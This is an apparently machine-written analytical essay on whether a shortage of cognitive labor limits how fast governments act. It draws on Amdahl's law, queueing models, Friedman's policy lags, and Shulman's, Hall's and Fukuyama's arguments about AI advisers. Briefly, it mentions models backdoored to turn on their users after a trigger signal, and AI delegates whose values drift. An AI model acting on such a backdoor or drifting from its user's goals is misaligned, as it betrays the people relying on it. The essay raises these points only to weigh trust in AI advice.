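# Whether a shortage of thinking is what limits how fast governments can act

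## What it means for thinking to be the limit on government speed

Government procedures, such as writing a rule, deciding on a permit application or passing a law, often take months or years. Much of the effort in them is cognitive labor, which is work that people or AI systems do by thinking, such as research, analysis, drafting, reviewing, planning and negotiating. AI systems can do a growing share of this work, and people disagree about how much faster that would make government. One view is that governments are slow mostly because they lack analysis, drafting and expert staff, so AI will speed up government about as much as it speeds up technology. The opposing view is that governments mostly wait for coalitions to form, for political will (the readiness of those with authority to accept the political consequences of a decision) and for legitimacy (the acceptance of a decision as rightfully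 made, including by those who opposed it), and that more analysis supplies none of these.

The question has arisen because technology may soon change much faster than legislatures and agencies can act. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, while the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems already improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Rules can become outdated in the meantime. Some impose duties on a model according to how much computing power was used to train it, but developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when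 the models run, which may make such thresholds less effective. By late 2026, complaints that governments were too slow were common. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cited a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, described the response of governments so far as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". Drafting takes labor, debate has to end in some kind of agreement, and waiting can have almost any cause, so it matters which of these takes up the time.

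### Binding constraints

If thinking is the limit on government speed, more cognitive labor would make governments act much sooner, and more of anything else would help little. Economists call such an input a binding constraint, an idea that comes from work on economic development. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) looked for a way to choose which reforms a developing country should attempt first. They objected to what they called the laundry-list approach, in which a government carries out whatever reforms are feasible on the assumption that any reform is good and more is better.

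Their model treats an economy as a set of distortions, each of which creates a gap between an activity's value to society and its value to the people who carry it out. For each distortion *j*, λ*j* measures how much welfare would rise if the government eased that distortion slightly, leaving aside the effects on the others. The most binding constraint is the distortion with the largest λ, so the advice is to start there.

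The largest distortion in an economy is not necessarily the one that most limits growth. Hausmann and colleagues gave the example of a country with very high taxes on borrowing abroad. Removing the taxes might do almost nothing for growth if the country already has enough savings but lacks demand for investment. Similarly, a ministry may be badly short of economists, but hiring twenty may hardly speed up a rule that can't be issued until a coalition partner consents.

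For questions of speed, then, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed up the result most, while more of the others would change little. A visible shortage of an input is not enough to show that it is the binding constraint. A constraint that binds today may stop binding once somebody eases it, and easing it can make another constraint worse. Hausmann and colleagues include a separate term in their equation for such interactions, which they thought nearly impossible to work out in advance. In an agency, the equivalent would be faster drafting that sends more drafts to the same few lawyers. The purpose of their diagnosis was to direct the "scarce political capital of reformers" to where it would achieve most. On this view, analysis helps a government use political will well but does not create it.

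Acting faster is also different from deciding better. An agency that suddenly has ten times as many hours of analysis can finish the same study in a tenth of the working time, or it can examine ten times as many options and finish on the same day as before. Only the first makes government faster. Acting faster can also make decisions worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who advised his brother the president during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy believed that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. Evidence that AI improves the quality of advice does not by itself support the claim that a shortage of thinking limits how fast governments can act.

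### Three lags in policy

Economists have long divided the delay in government action into stages. The best-known division is from Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), which splits the delay in responding to a recession or boom into three parts: the time from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. For short, these are the recognition lag, the decision lag and the effect lag.

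More analysis would most obviously help officials recognize that action is needed. Friedman observed that the lag in recognizing this need could be negative if officials could accurately forecast what the economy would do without them, because they could then act before the need arose. He did not think they could, and given forecasters' record, he preferred a prompt evaluation of the current situation. He also thought the lag was unlikely to be negligible, judging by the past record of people who interpreted business conditions.

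In Friedman's account, the length of the decision lag depends heavily on the kind of action. A central bank can buy securities very quickly. Changing taxes takes considerably longer, and changing government spending on goods and services takes longest, because it takes time to get projects under way with any efficiency. Friedman held that tax changes would face a substantial delay even if officials had prescribed in advance exactly which rates and exemptions to change in each situation, so that deciding took no time. Taxpayers, the businesses that collect taxes for the government and the tax administrators would all still have to learn of the change and adjust their procedures. He also mentioned printed forms, which are dated, but the rest of the example does not depend on the technology of 1948. In another passage, which the American Institute for Economic Research reproduces, he added that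 inertia and political considerations make officials slow to reverse a policy that has turned out wrong, which also lengthens the time between seeing the need and acting on it.

He thought that legal or administrative reform could do little or nothing about the effect lag. He also suggested, as a first approximation, that the policies quickest to adopt are the slowest to work. In his account, central bank purchases can be ordered quickly but take a long time to have an effect, while public spending is slow to begin but raises employment almost at once. He called much of this analysis highly conjectural, and said that no trustworthy evidence existed on the length of the effect lag.

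Friedman's remedy was to have officials decide less often. Under his proposal, the government would set its tax rates and benefit rules and keep them unchanged through the business cycle. In a recession, tax receipts would then fall and payments to the unemployed would rise without anyone making a decision, which removes the recognition lag and can make the decision lag negligible. The government can therefore act faster without additional thinking during the recession, but only if the people who would otherwise argue then have already agreed on the rules.

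### Four kinds of time

To judge whether a shortage of cognitive labor causes a delay, we need to know what the matter is waiting for, and lags identify only the stage at which the delay occurs. The quantity to explain is elapsed time, the calendar time from when a problem or application appears to when government action takes effect. (*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the term "governance latency" for a related quantity, the delay between the emergence of a structural problem and the capacity of institutions to respond effectively.) Elapsed time divides into four parts, any of which can occur in the recognition lag or the decision lag.

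Working time is time someone spends on the matter, as when an economist estimates what a rule would cost or a lawyer drafts its text. Queueing time is time the matter waits because the people who must handle it are busy with other work. Mandated waiting is time that law or procedure requires to pass, such as a public comment period, usually for reasons unrelated to how busy officials are. Waiting for agreement is time the matter waits because people whose agreement is required have not given it. Political scientists use "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is required to change policy.

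The United States Congress after the elections of November 2026 is a current example of waiting for agreement. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if the rules slow development. A bill still needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. The Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, so even if all of them voted in favor, an override would need 11 more senators and as many as 40 more representatives. Wiblin thought the 60 votes were probably within reach but an override would be pretty hard. Having a perfect draft of the bill on the first day of the session would not change how many more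 votes it needs.

Most cases are more mixed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) studies North Carolina's AI roadmap, based partly on interviews with people who took part in it. Some of their explanations concern the authority the state shares with other levels of government and the risk that a state law would be challenged in court. Others concern staff. One interviewee reported that the people who would have to carry out the plans were overwhelmed, and that some commitments were fitted to the available capacity because they would otherwise demand "too much effort and human capacity". Both kinds of explanation may well be true of the same roadmap. But interviews like these don't show how many months of delay each cause accounts for, which we would need to know to tell which constraint binds.

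Queueing and waiting for agreement are especially easy to confuse, since in both cases a file sits on someone's desk. A rough test is whether a minister would deal with the file tomorrow if she had nothing else to do. If she would, the file is in a queue. If she would still put it off, it is waiting for her agreement, however full her diary is. Negotiation counts as cognitive labor, so the hours negotiators spend on proposals and meetings are working time. Waiting for agreement covers only the time when a party has an offer and does not accept it.

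### A rule that takes 48 months

The arithmetic for how much it helps to speed up one of the four parts comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the idea that the way to make computers faster was to connect many processors in parallel. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed in production runs were for managing data, and these appeared to have to run in sequence. Even on generous assumptions about reducing it, this overhead would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

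His paper contains no equations, but later engineers put the argument into a formula known as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a change makes a share *p* of the total time *s* times faster and leaves the remainder alone. Then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

However large *s* becomes, the term (1 − *p*) does not shrink, so the whole can become at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Hill and Marty (2017) give an example in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*. If a program spends 75 percent of its time in one function and engineers make that function infinitely fast, the whole program runs at most four times faster. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the same ceiling to jobs that AI can partly do. If a quarter of a job stays as slow as it was, AI can achieve at most a fourfold gain.

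In an invented example, a rule takes an agency 48 months from start to finish. Officials work on it for 6 months. It sits in queues for 18 months, waits 8 months because the law requires it, and waits 16 months for agreement. Working time is 6/48 of the total, so *p* is 0.125. If AI lets officials work ten times faster and nothing else changes, the rule takes 0.875 + 0.0125 = 0.8875 of the original time, or 42.6 months. The table shows this case and some others.

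| Case | Working | Queueing | Mandated | Agreement | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| Work ten times faster | 0.6 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 42.6 |
| Work ten times faster, no queue | 0.6 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24.6 |
| Unlimited thinking | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Everything ten times faster | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Doing the work ten times faster saves little more than five months. If the queue disappears as well, the rule takes about half as long as before. More thinking can't bring the total below 24 months unless it changes the waiting periods set by law or makes veto players more willing to agree. Whether better analysis and negotiation can produce agreement is one of the main points in dispute. If technology moves ten times faster and government is to keep pace, the rule has to be ready in 4.8 months. With no queue and only 0.6 months of work,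 4.2 months remain for legally required waiting and reaching agreement, which now take 24 months and would have to become nearly six times shorter.

In this example, unlimited cognitive labor would save 24 months, instant agreement would save 16 and abolishing the mandated periods would save 8. At the start, cognitive labor is the most valuable thing to add, but agreement is not far behind, so labor is only loosely the binding constraint. Once AI has supplied the labor, waiting for agreement takes 16 of the remaining 24.6 months and is plainly the binding constraint. Someone who predicts that AI could halve the time and someone who predicts that government will fall far behind technology can both correctly cite this rule.

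The example assumes that the four kinds of time follow one another, but in practice they overlap. If a draft waits four months in an economist's queue while a coalition partner refuses consent for the same four months, ending only one of the delays saves no time. The months of queueing in an agency's records are therefore the most that a shorter queue could save. Amdahl's law also assumes that the task stays the same size. Computer scientists later objected that people who get a faster machine often give it a bigger problem, and officials with faster tools may likewise write longer analyses. In that case government may make better decisions but take just as long to make them.

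### Why queues count as a shortage of labor

The third row of the table assumes that the queue disappears when people work faster. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a reason to expect something close to this.

In the simplest model there is one server, who might be a single reviewing official. Matters arrive at random at an average rate λ (here an arrival rate, unrelated to the λ of growth diagnostics) and the official can handle them at an average rate μ, which has to be greater than λ or the queue grows without end. The time that each matter takes also varies at random, and there is no limit on how many can wait. The load, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of the time in which the official is busy. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* shows, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ). The average handling time is 1/μ. Subtracting the handling time leaves the time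 spent purely in waiting, and this simplifies to

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average handling time

When an official is busy 50 percent of the time, a matter waits, on average, for as long as it takes to handle. At 95 percent, it waits 19 times as long. A review that takes one week of work then spends an average of 19 weeks in the queue, so the work makes up one week out of 20. An official this busy has very little slack, so whenever several matters arrive close together, she needs a long time to catch up.

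If the official starts to work twice as fast while the same number of matters arrive, two things happen. Her load falls by half, from 95 to 47.5 percent, so that the average wait is 0.475/0.525, or about 0.9 handling times. And each handling time is half as long as it was. The wait is now about 0.45 of the old handling times where it used to be 19, which is 42 times shorter. The effect is smaller at lower loads, but it is always more than proportional:

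| Load before | Wait before | Wait after work becomes twice as fast | How many times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.41 | 22 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.45 | 42 |

(Both waits are in units of the old handling time.)

The invented rule spends 18 months in queues and 6 months being worked on. In this model, that three-to-one ratio corresponds to offices with a load of 75 percent. If the people in those offices work twice as fast, working time drops to 3 months and queueing to 1.8, and the rule takes 28.8 months. That is far less than the 42.6 months it took with a tenfold speed-up that left the queue unchanged. When the queue can shrink too, the model puts it at a day or two after a tenfold speed-up, so the assumption that it vanishes was nearly right.

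Queueing time counts as a shortage of cognitive labor. Nobody is thinking about a matter while it waits, but it waits because staff have too few hours to think about everything that has arrived. More staff or faster staff would shorten the wait.

The number 42 is not a forecast, because real offices have several reviewers, put urgent files first and rush to meet deadlines. More general formulas multiply the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) by a term for how irregular the arrivals and handling times are, so waits still rise steeply near full load, but the exact multiple varies. The calculation also assumes that the number of arrivals stays the same. If AI makes officials twice as fast but also doubles the number of applications, the load stays at 95 percent and the wait falls only by half. Some queues are for a particular person, such as a judge or a minister, who must by law handle the matter personally.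 AI can shorten the reading and drafting around such a decision, but by Amdahl's law, the part that the person must still do alone limits the total speedup.

The share of time officials spend working on a rule does not by itself show how much cognitive labor limits speed. If they work on it for only an eighth of the 48 months, AI could still save more than an eighth of the time when the other months include a queue for busy officials. But a file waiting for a veto player will keep waiting however many analysts the agency employs. The shares of working and waiting time for actual rules, permits and laws have to be measured, and for each month in which nobody worked, researchers need to find out whether the next person to act was busy, was required by procedure to wait, or did not want to agree.

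## The case that AI can speed up government as much as technology

The optimistic case depends on analysis changing veto players' minds, since more analysis can't otherwise shorten the wait for their agreement. Suppose a health minister refuses to order a vaccine early because she underestimates the harm of a longer lockdown, or because she expects to be blamed if the vaccine fails. Better advice might end the delay, even though it looks like a wait for agreement.

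Carl Shulman, a researcher whose detailed accounts of superhuman AI have influenced many people in the field, gave a full version of this case in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He did not set it out as a formal argument, but it amounts to three premises:

1. Government is slow because thinking is scarce. Journalists, scientists, officials, politicians and voters all do cognitive labor, and expert, honest cognitive labor is in short supply.
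2. AI makes thinking abundant, and this is the kind of work where adding AI makes the most difference.
3. Political obstacles are themselves largely failures of information or capacity. Leaders misjudge consequences, lack people they trust to carry out decisions, and fear a public that can't tell who is to blame.

If all three premises hold, AI should speed up government about as much as it speeds up technology. The first two alone would only halve the time that the invented rule takes, while technology moves ten times faster. So the third premise has to cover most of the waiting for agreement, as well as lawmakers' willingness to shorten legal waiting periods. Shulman spends more of the interview on better decisions than on faster ones, and he does not estimate how much faster government as a whole would become.

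### COVID-19 with AI advisers

Wiblin asked where in policymaking accurate forecasts would help, and Shulman used the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, starting well before it began. Public health researchers already knew from the 1918 flu that a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people, and SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses were a danger. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. Given the yearly odds of a pandemic, he thinks it was worth spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention, perhaps $100 billion. That money would have paid for surveillance networks and flexible sensors, and hospitals in Wuhan would have identified the new pathogen sooner after the first patients arrived, shortening what Friedman called the recognition lag.

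Local officials in China may have slowed the flow of information to their superiors because a panic could hurt their careers. In Shulman's version, the national leadership has AI systems that read the newspapers and the conflicting local reports and forecast how likely the outbreak is to get out of control and damage the party. The local officials have AI advisers too. An official who follows advice that everyone regards as honest can point to that advice if people later complain, so he has less reason to play down the outbreak. While containment was still possible, AI advisers would also have helped governments stop outgoing flights and judge whether their contact tracing was sufficient.

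In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed its own COVID-19 test, which was faulty, and meanwhile prevented others from testing. Shulman imagines a president who overrules the CDC because an AI adviser he trusts forecasts how the spread of the disease will hurt his chances of reelection and shows which choices would help.

Shulman thinks that Operation Warp Speed, the US program that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished, should have spent at least ten times as much. European countries haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He blames this partly on fear. Politicians look foolish if they pay for a vaccine that fails, but they are rarely blamed for the lives a larger order would have saved. If everyone could see that an AI system they trusted, which he calls HonestGPT, recommended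 the larger purchase, a politician who refused would look worse.

The last big time saving comes from testing the vaccines in challenge trials, where researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. Shulman's AI adviser tells President Trump, who wanted a vaccine before the election, that these trials would allow distribution months earlier. It also lists what would hold them up, such as quibbles over which version of the pathogen to use and commissions that take the weekend off when they could have decided three days earlier. It recommends replacing a specific person or canceling a specific regulation.

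Shulman also expects similar gains in handling school closures and distrust of vaccines. Apart from the months saved by challenge trials, he doesn't estimate how much time each step would save, and where the pandemic delays actually arose is a separate question. The delays in his examples have different causes. The price negotiations were held up by a lack of agreement. The commission didn't need more analysis to meet over the weekend. The adviser could tell the president that the commission was delaying him by three days, but that would help only if he had the power to make it meet.

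### How advice would turn into speed

Shulman's story contains three mechanisms, and they rest on different assumptions.

AI could speed up government by showing leaders what serves their own goals. A president who wants to be reelected, for example, learns from an AI adviser that a blocked test will cost him votes, so he unblocks it. The president has to trust the adviser, but the public doesn't have to. His interests also have to match good policy. Shulman argues that they do in this example, because early vaccines and short lockdowns were better policy and would also have helped the president's campaign. If a delay had suited the president, the same adviser could have helped him arrange one.

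The second mechanism is a larger supply of trusted staff. Even a president who badly wants a faster vaccine can't understand all the technology, be present in every office, or hire enough experts he trusts. AI could supply as many as he needs. This is the most direct claim that cognitive labor is the binding constraint, and it is plausible wherever a decision has been made but stalls as it passes down through the government. Here too, only the leader has to trust the AI. Government could speed up even if his interests don't match good policy, since Shulman expects AI to remove the shortage for "any particular goal". But more staff wouldn't give the president more authority. If the law gives an agency the power to approve something, his assistants can't approve it in the agency's place, however many he has.

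The third mechanism works through the public. Politicians can cite the advice to deflect blame when they do something controversial, and voters can hold it against them when they ignore it and things go wrong. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a similar check, in which citizens use AI to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their past statements, though he also describes a scenario of state surveillance like that in Orwell's *1984*. Leaders' interests do not have to match good policy in advance, because fear of voters is supposed to bring them into line. However, this mechanism requires much wider trust than the other two, and the voters who trust the advice have to care enough to act on it.

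### Wiblin's objections

Wiblin spoke for a skeptic who suspects that people from the hard sciences think social problems are as easy to solve as physics problems. On this view, some social questions can't be answered until somebody runs experiments that an AI can't run. Shulman replied that some people forecast the answers to such questions better than others, so there is something to know, and that people understand disease and the economy far better than they did 200 years ago. He argued that AI will put vastly more effort into the same questions.

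Differences in forecasting skill show that AI advisers could bring everyone closer to the best forecasters. It is less clear how far AI could surpass them. Shulman later cautioned that a program can learn from millions of separate games of Go, while the world economy has only one history. He expects many answers to remain probabilities, and thinks AI would help by giving an unbiased estimate of, say, 70 percent where interested parties now act as if the probability were 0 or 100. Ministers who accept that estimate can still disagree about whether to act on it.

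His own example raises a different difficulty. He said the people who believed vaccines could arrive much faster than ever before tended to be those who understood the subject deeply, and that their view had less influence than it should have. So in 2020 somebody had already done the thinking, but politicians couldn't tell which experts to believe. More analysis helps with that only if politicians trust it.

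Some knowledge also takes calendar time to acquire. In the companion interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman allowed that this could be a real limit, as when someone wants to watch 80 years of human brain development. He was discussing economic growth and had found no such delay that would stop it. Wiblin, the interviewer, thought experiments in the physical and social sciences were a more plausible limit. A government faces the same kind of wait if it wants to see whether a policy works before extending it.

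The second objection was that many people would distrust and ignore even an AI adviser with an excellent record. Shulman answered that leaders can act on advice without convincing everyone else. He said the top leaders in China or the United States want popular or effective results and can use AI systems that their own allies build or audit. He added that if even 5 percent of voters became swing voters because they took reliable AI assessments seriously, the political effect could be enormous.

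The first of these replies works only if allies can reliably vouch for the system. Shulman acknowledges that this is hard at present, because someone can train a model to behave normally until it receives a special signal and then act against its user.

The 5 percent could decide a close election. If those voters would otherwise split evenly, voting together adds five points to one party's margin. That wouldn't change the winner where one party usually wins by twenty points. Voters also vote on all of a party's policies at once, so someone who learns that her party delayed a vaccine may still vote for it because she prefers its tax policy.

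The American midterm campaign of 2026 gives some idea of how far away such a bloc is. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8 percent of 5,273 adults surveyed were using chatbots for election information. Of those, 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to vote, or about 3 percent of all adults. That is closer to Shulman's number than one might expect, but a person can ask for suggestions and still vote as they always have. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the researcher Rafael Batista warned that a chatbot might pick out material that reinforces the way someone already leans, and leave them more confident without having learned much. According to Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială* (2026), only 1 percent of respondents to a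 survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants trusted chatbots on political questions, while 27 percent trusted national news outlets.

Chatbots are not yet very reliable on elections. The Brennan Center for Justice found that they rejected election conspiracy theories even when researchers insisted, but 32.5 percent of their answers contained at least one factual error, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). Shulman was describing future systems, so these errors don't refute him, but the trust his third mechanism relies on would still have to be established.

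To address this, he proposes that rival parties each train or check a model for its accuracy in predicting events, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find which claims the model represents as true. If the rivals' models gave the same answer, even voters who didn't understand the methods would have a reason to believe it, just as they have a reason to believe that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago because scientists of every religion agree on it.

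Agreement can have other causes, though. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and Sho Miyazaki ran during Japan's February 2026 general election. They made up 36,300 voter profiles and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party each voter should support. For voters with left-leaning policy views, all five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held broadly similar positions. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could read. Japan's major news outlets block AI crawlers, while the Communist Party's newspaper is free to read online, and the models treated it as a credible news source. A voter who compared models from different companies would have found that they agreed. Shulman's tests are much stricter than that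 comparison, but a bystander may not be able to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

Shulman calls the ability of different parties to trust that an AI is honest a "potentially absolutely critical linchpin". He thinks establishing that trust is hardest early on, when one company or country is well ahead and the others can't check its systems. Governments would also most need to speed up during that period.

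Wiblin's last objection was that politics is a contest for power. He suggested that the Democrats, who were running against Trump in 2020 and had doubts about a rapid vaccine, would have asked their own advisers how to slow it down. Shulman replied that most activists, elites and ordinary voters would find deliberate sabotage horrible, so it helps a party only when the public blames the wrong people. As an example, he mentioned the accusation that Republicans in Congress under Obama created gridlock and then campaigned against it. If voters could ask an AI who was responsible, the tactic would stop working.

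This works well against hidden sabotage but much less well against open disagreement, where each side says what it is blocking and its own voters approve. If an opposition sincerely fears a rushed vaccine, an AI has nothing to expose. Opponents would also have their own AI. Shulman says abundant cognitive labor would let people build far more thorough propaganda for positions that now have few capable defenders. He thinks AI will make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is hugely better.

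Shulman suggested that countries might hold elections more often if technology starts to change ten or a hundred times faster. Wiblin pointed out that in the United States this would probably take a constitutional amendment. Shulman had already said that such changes need a lot of foresight and buy-in and meet "great inertia and resistance". This obstacle isn't a failure of information, and he offered no way for AI advisers to overcome it.

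### Handing over decisions

Even with excellent advice, a human still has to make the decision, and humans might keep that role for a long time. In the companion interview, Wiblin suggested to Shulman that people may be unwilling to replace a company's chief executive with an AI, in which case the rest of the company can move only as fast as she works out what she wants.

Shulman did not expect this to last once AI could do the job. Management is highly paid, so it is among the most rewarding places to use AI, and firms that let AI manage them would earn more or avoid bankruptcy. If a law reserved certain decisions for people, someone would approve whatever the AI advisers sent up, as chief executives and politicians already do with memos their subordinates write. Where such laws were costly, there would be pressure to relax them. Wiblin added, in a point Shulman thought very important, that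 adoption might be slow while managers have to work out how to use AI, then speed up sharply once AI can work that out too.

The commercial part of the argument applies poorly to government, because a ministry that keeps its human decision-makers doesn't go bankrupt, although a country that falls behind its rivals may face other pressure. The part about signatures is more relevant, since a minister who signs without reading has almost no work left that only she can do. But she will sign quickly only what she is already content to leave to her advisers. A coalition partner who objects to a bill has no reason to rubber-stamp it, and a law that requires human decisions can be relaxed only if those with the power to change it agree.

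### Political superintelligence

Hall, who ran the Japanese experiment, is also among the optimists. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay for his research lab's newsletter, he argues that AI makes intelligence cheap in the way the printing press made information cheap. With the right design, he thinks, everyone could have a kind of political superintelligence, by which he means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions to see reality more clearly, understand tradeoffs, contest power and act more effectively. Shulman concentrates on people who already hold power, whereas Hall wants to equip voters as well, and he spends much of the essay on what somebody would have to build first. (He discloses paid advisory work for Meta, among others.)

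Hall divides the task into three layers. The information layer would make voters and governments better informed. He cites Snyder and Strömberg's research on American newspapers, which found that where coverage was more intensive, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder. This is some evidence for the third premise, since it suggests that better information changes how politicians behave, though harder-working legislators don't necessarily pass laws sooner. Hall also expects AI to shorten waiting times in the courts. He proposes better tests of how models handle political questions, with geopolitical forecasting as a hard case. He also proposes giving AI access to good news sources and building tools with policymakers. One congressman told him that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is invaluable for outlining legislation.

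In the representation layer, each citizen has an automated delegate that follows city council and school board meetings, claims benefits, files comments on proposed rules and suggests how to vote. Hall said in an interview for *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson 2026) that much of the public's dissatisfaction with government comes from basic failures of process, such as difficulty renewing a driver's license, and that agents could handle chores like this. He thinks they could also give busy people a say in meetings and primaries that a small, extreme minority now dominates.

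Hall's own experiments show why AI delegates aren't ready. Agents' stated values drifted as they did repetitive work. An AI that advised on shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal flipped its recommendations. The companies that make the models can also alter a delegate at any time, even if its user wants to complain about that company. Hall would start where failure does little harm, such as shareholder votes and school boards. He also wants tools to detect drift and guarantees that an agent follows its user, not the company.

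The governance layer concerns who writes the rules for these systems. Hall suggests a constitutional convention at which companies, governments, researchers and civil society negotiate binding limits. He also suggests that each company commit to outside review with the power to halt it, provided that its competitors do the same. Clark (2026), summarizing the essay in *Import AI 451*, concludes that a political superintelligence is only as valuable as its interfaces with people and institutions. He adds that society needs technical ways to check such systems, and regulation that makes AI companies more transparent.

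Hall does not accept the third premise in full. He writes that many political problems come from conflicts of values and positions that no amount of intelligence can resolve. He also wants humans to oversee AI government without signing off on every decision, which would slow it down, but he leaves open how much approval to require. Removing the humans does not guarantee speed either. In another of his experiments, he gave a group of AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done.

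## The case that agreement is scarcer than analysis

The opposing case begins with Hall's admission that intelligence can't resolve conflicts of values. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made that case in an October 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He assumed for the sake of argument that machines will become more intelligent than people in certain respects, and he expected huge productivity gains from them. But he denied that a lack of cognitive ability is the binding constraint on economic growth today. He argued that humanity already has more cognitive ability than ever before, and that growth is limited by how that intelligence interacts with the material world.

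He described this limit at three levels. The first is that the planet lacks the resources for 8 billion people to live as Americans do. The second is that new products need a long series of trials and failures, which he thinks no amount of intelligence can simulate. The third, the one that bears on government, is political and social.

### The water system

Fukuyama heard an engineer at a leading AI company suggest in a presentation that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. He objected that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay higher charges for a new one. Unionized water workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want the streets torn up for new pipes. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. Many poor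 countries also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and are ready to use violence against anyone who gets in their way. Fukuyama wrote that a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have no way of overcoming it.

The example fits poorly with Shulman's third premise, which treats political obstacles as largely failures of information or capacity. Most of the people who block the water system are not obviously mistaken about anything. A pump operator who expects to lose his job to automation is probably right, and a better forecast would only make him more certain. The premise fits the residents better. Some of them may refuse to pay more because they doubt that the authority will ever deliver reliable water, and evidence they trusted might persuade them. But most of the opponents on Fukuyama's list would not drop their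 objections if they knew all the facts. His example is a composite, though, and he doesn't name a city or estimate how much delay each group causes.

His remark that humanity has more cognitive ability than ever is weaker support. The world also has more electricity than ever, but a particular factory may still be short of it. The water example is more relevant because it at least addresses what additional cognitive ability would achieve.

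Fukuyama gave two further reasons for doubt in an interview with the podcast host Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*. The first was that political intelligence, unlike the mathematical kind, depends entirely on context. He said that some things are doable in China but not in India, or in some Indian states but not others, and that the best leaders draw on experiences that would be hard for a computer to extract and weigh. The second was that nobody will want to give up power, whatever a machine recommends. If AI systems became good at political judgment, the first reason would weaken, but the second would not, because it concerns what the people receiving the advice want.

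### Proposals that do not pass

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had made a related argument in *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, written for Arena Magazine in January 2025. He was replying to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on where more intelligence would help most. Ball found it plausible that more intelligence would speed up biology, but thought it less likely to improve the American health care and defense procurement systems. People have had creative ideas for improving both for decades, he wrote, but the political will has been missing. He thought it "not obvious that intelligence itself solves this bottleneck", a more cautious claim than Fukuyama's.

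Ball's example was a medicine made for a single patient. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs in the United States, relies on clinical trials, and nobody can run an ordinary trial of a drug that only one person will ever take. Such medicines can't reach the market unless the rules change. Ball had no doubt that AI systems could propose new rules, and he thought the best models of the time were already competent at it. He considered it an entirely separate question whether the proposals would matter in the political process. Legislators evidently had no trouble producing bills. Ball pointed out that state legislatures had nearly 650 AI bills in 2024, and he expected close to a thousand in 2025.

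Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy* quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who made the same observation about Congress after covering it for almost 20 years. Congress is littered with proposals for universal preschool, a new health system, a decarbonized economy and prizes for drug development, he wrote, and "They just don't pass." This suggests that ideas are plentiful but doesn't quite establish it. Congress could have many proposals and still lack ones worked out in enough detail to attract a majority, which take much more labor to write.

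Klein blamed institutions that give too many people a veto, borrowing Fukuyama's word "vetocracy". Fukuyama had used it in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), where he argued that checks and balances, combined with ideological polarization, let too many actors block changes in policy. He thought that the United States needed stronger mechanisms to force collective decisions, but that it was unlikely to get them without a systemic crisis, because courts and interest groups play such a large role in government.

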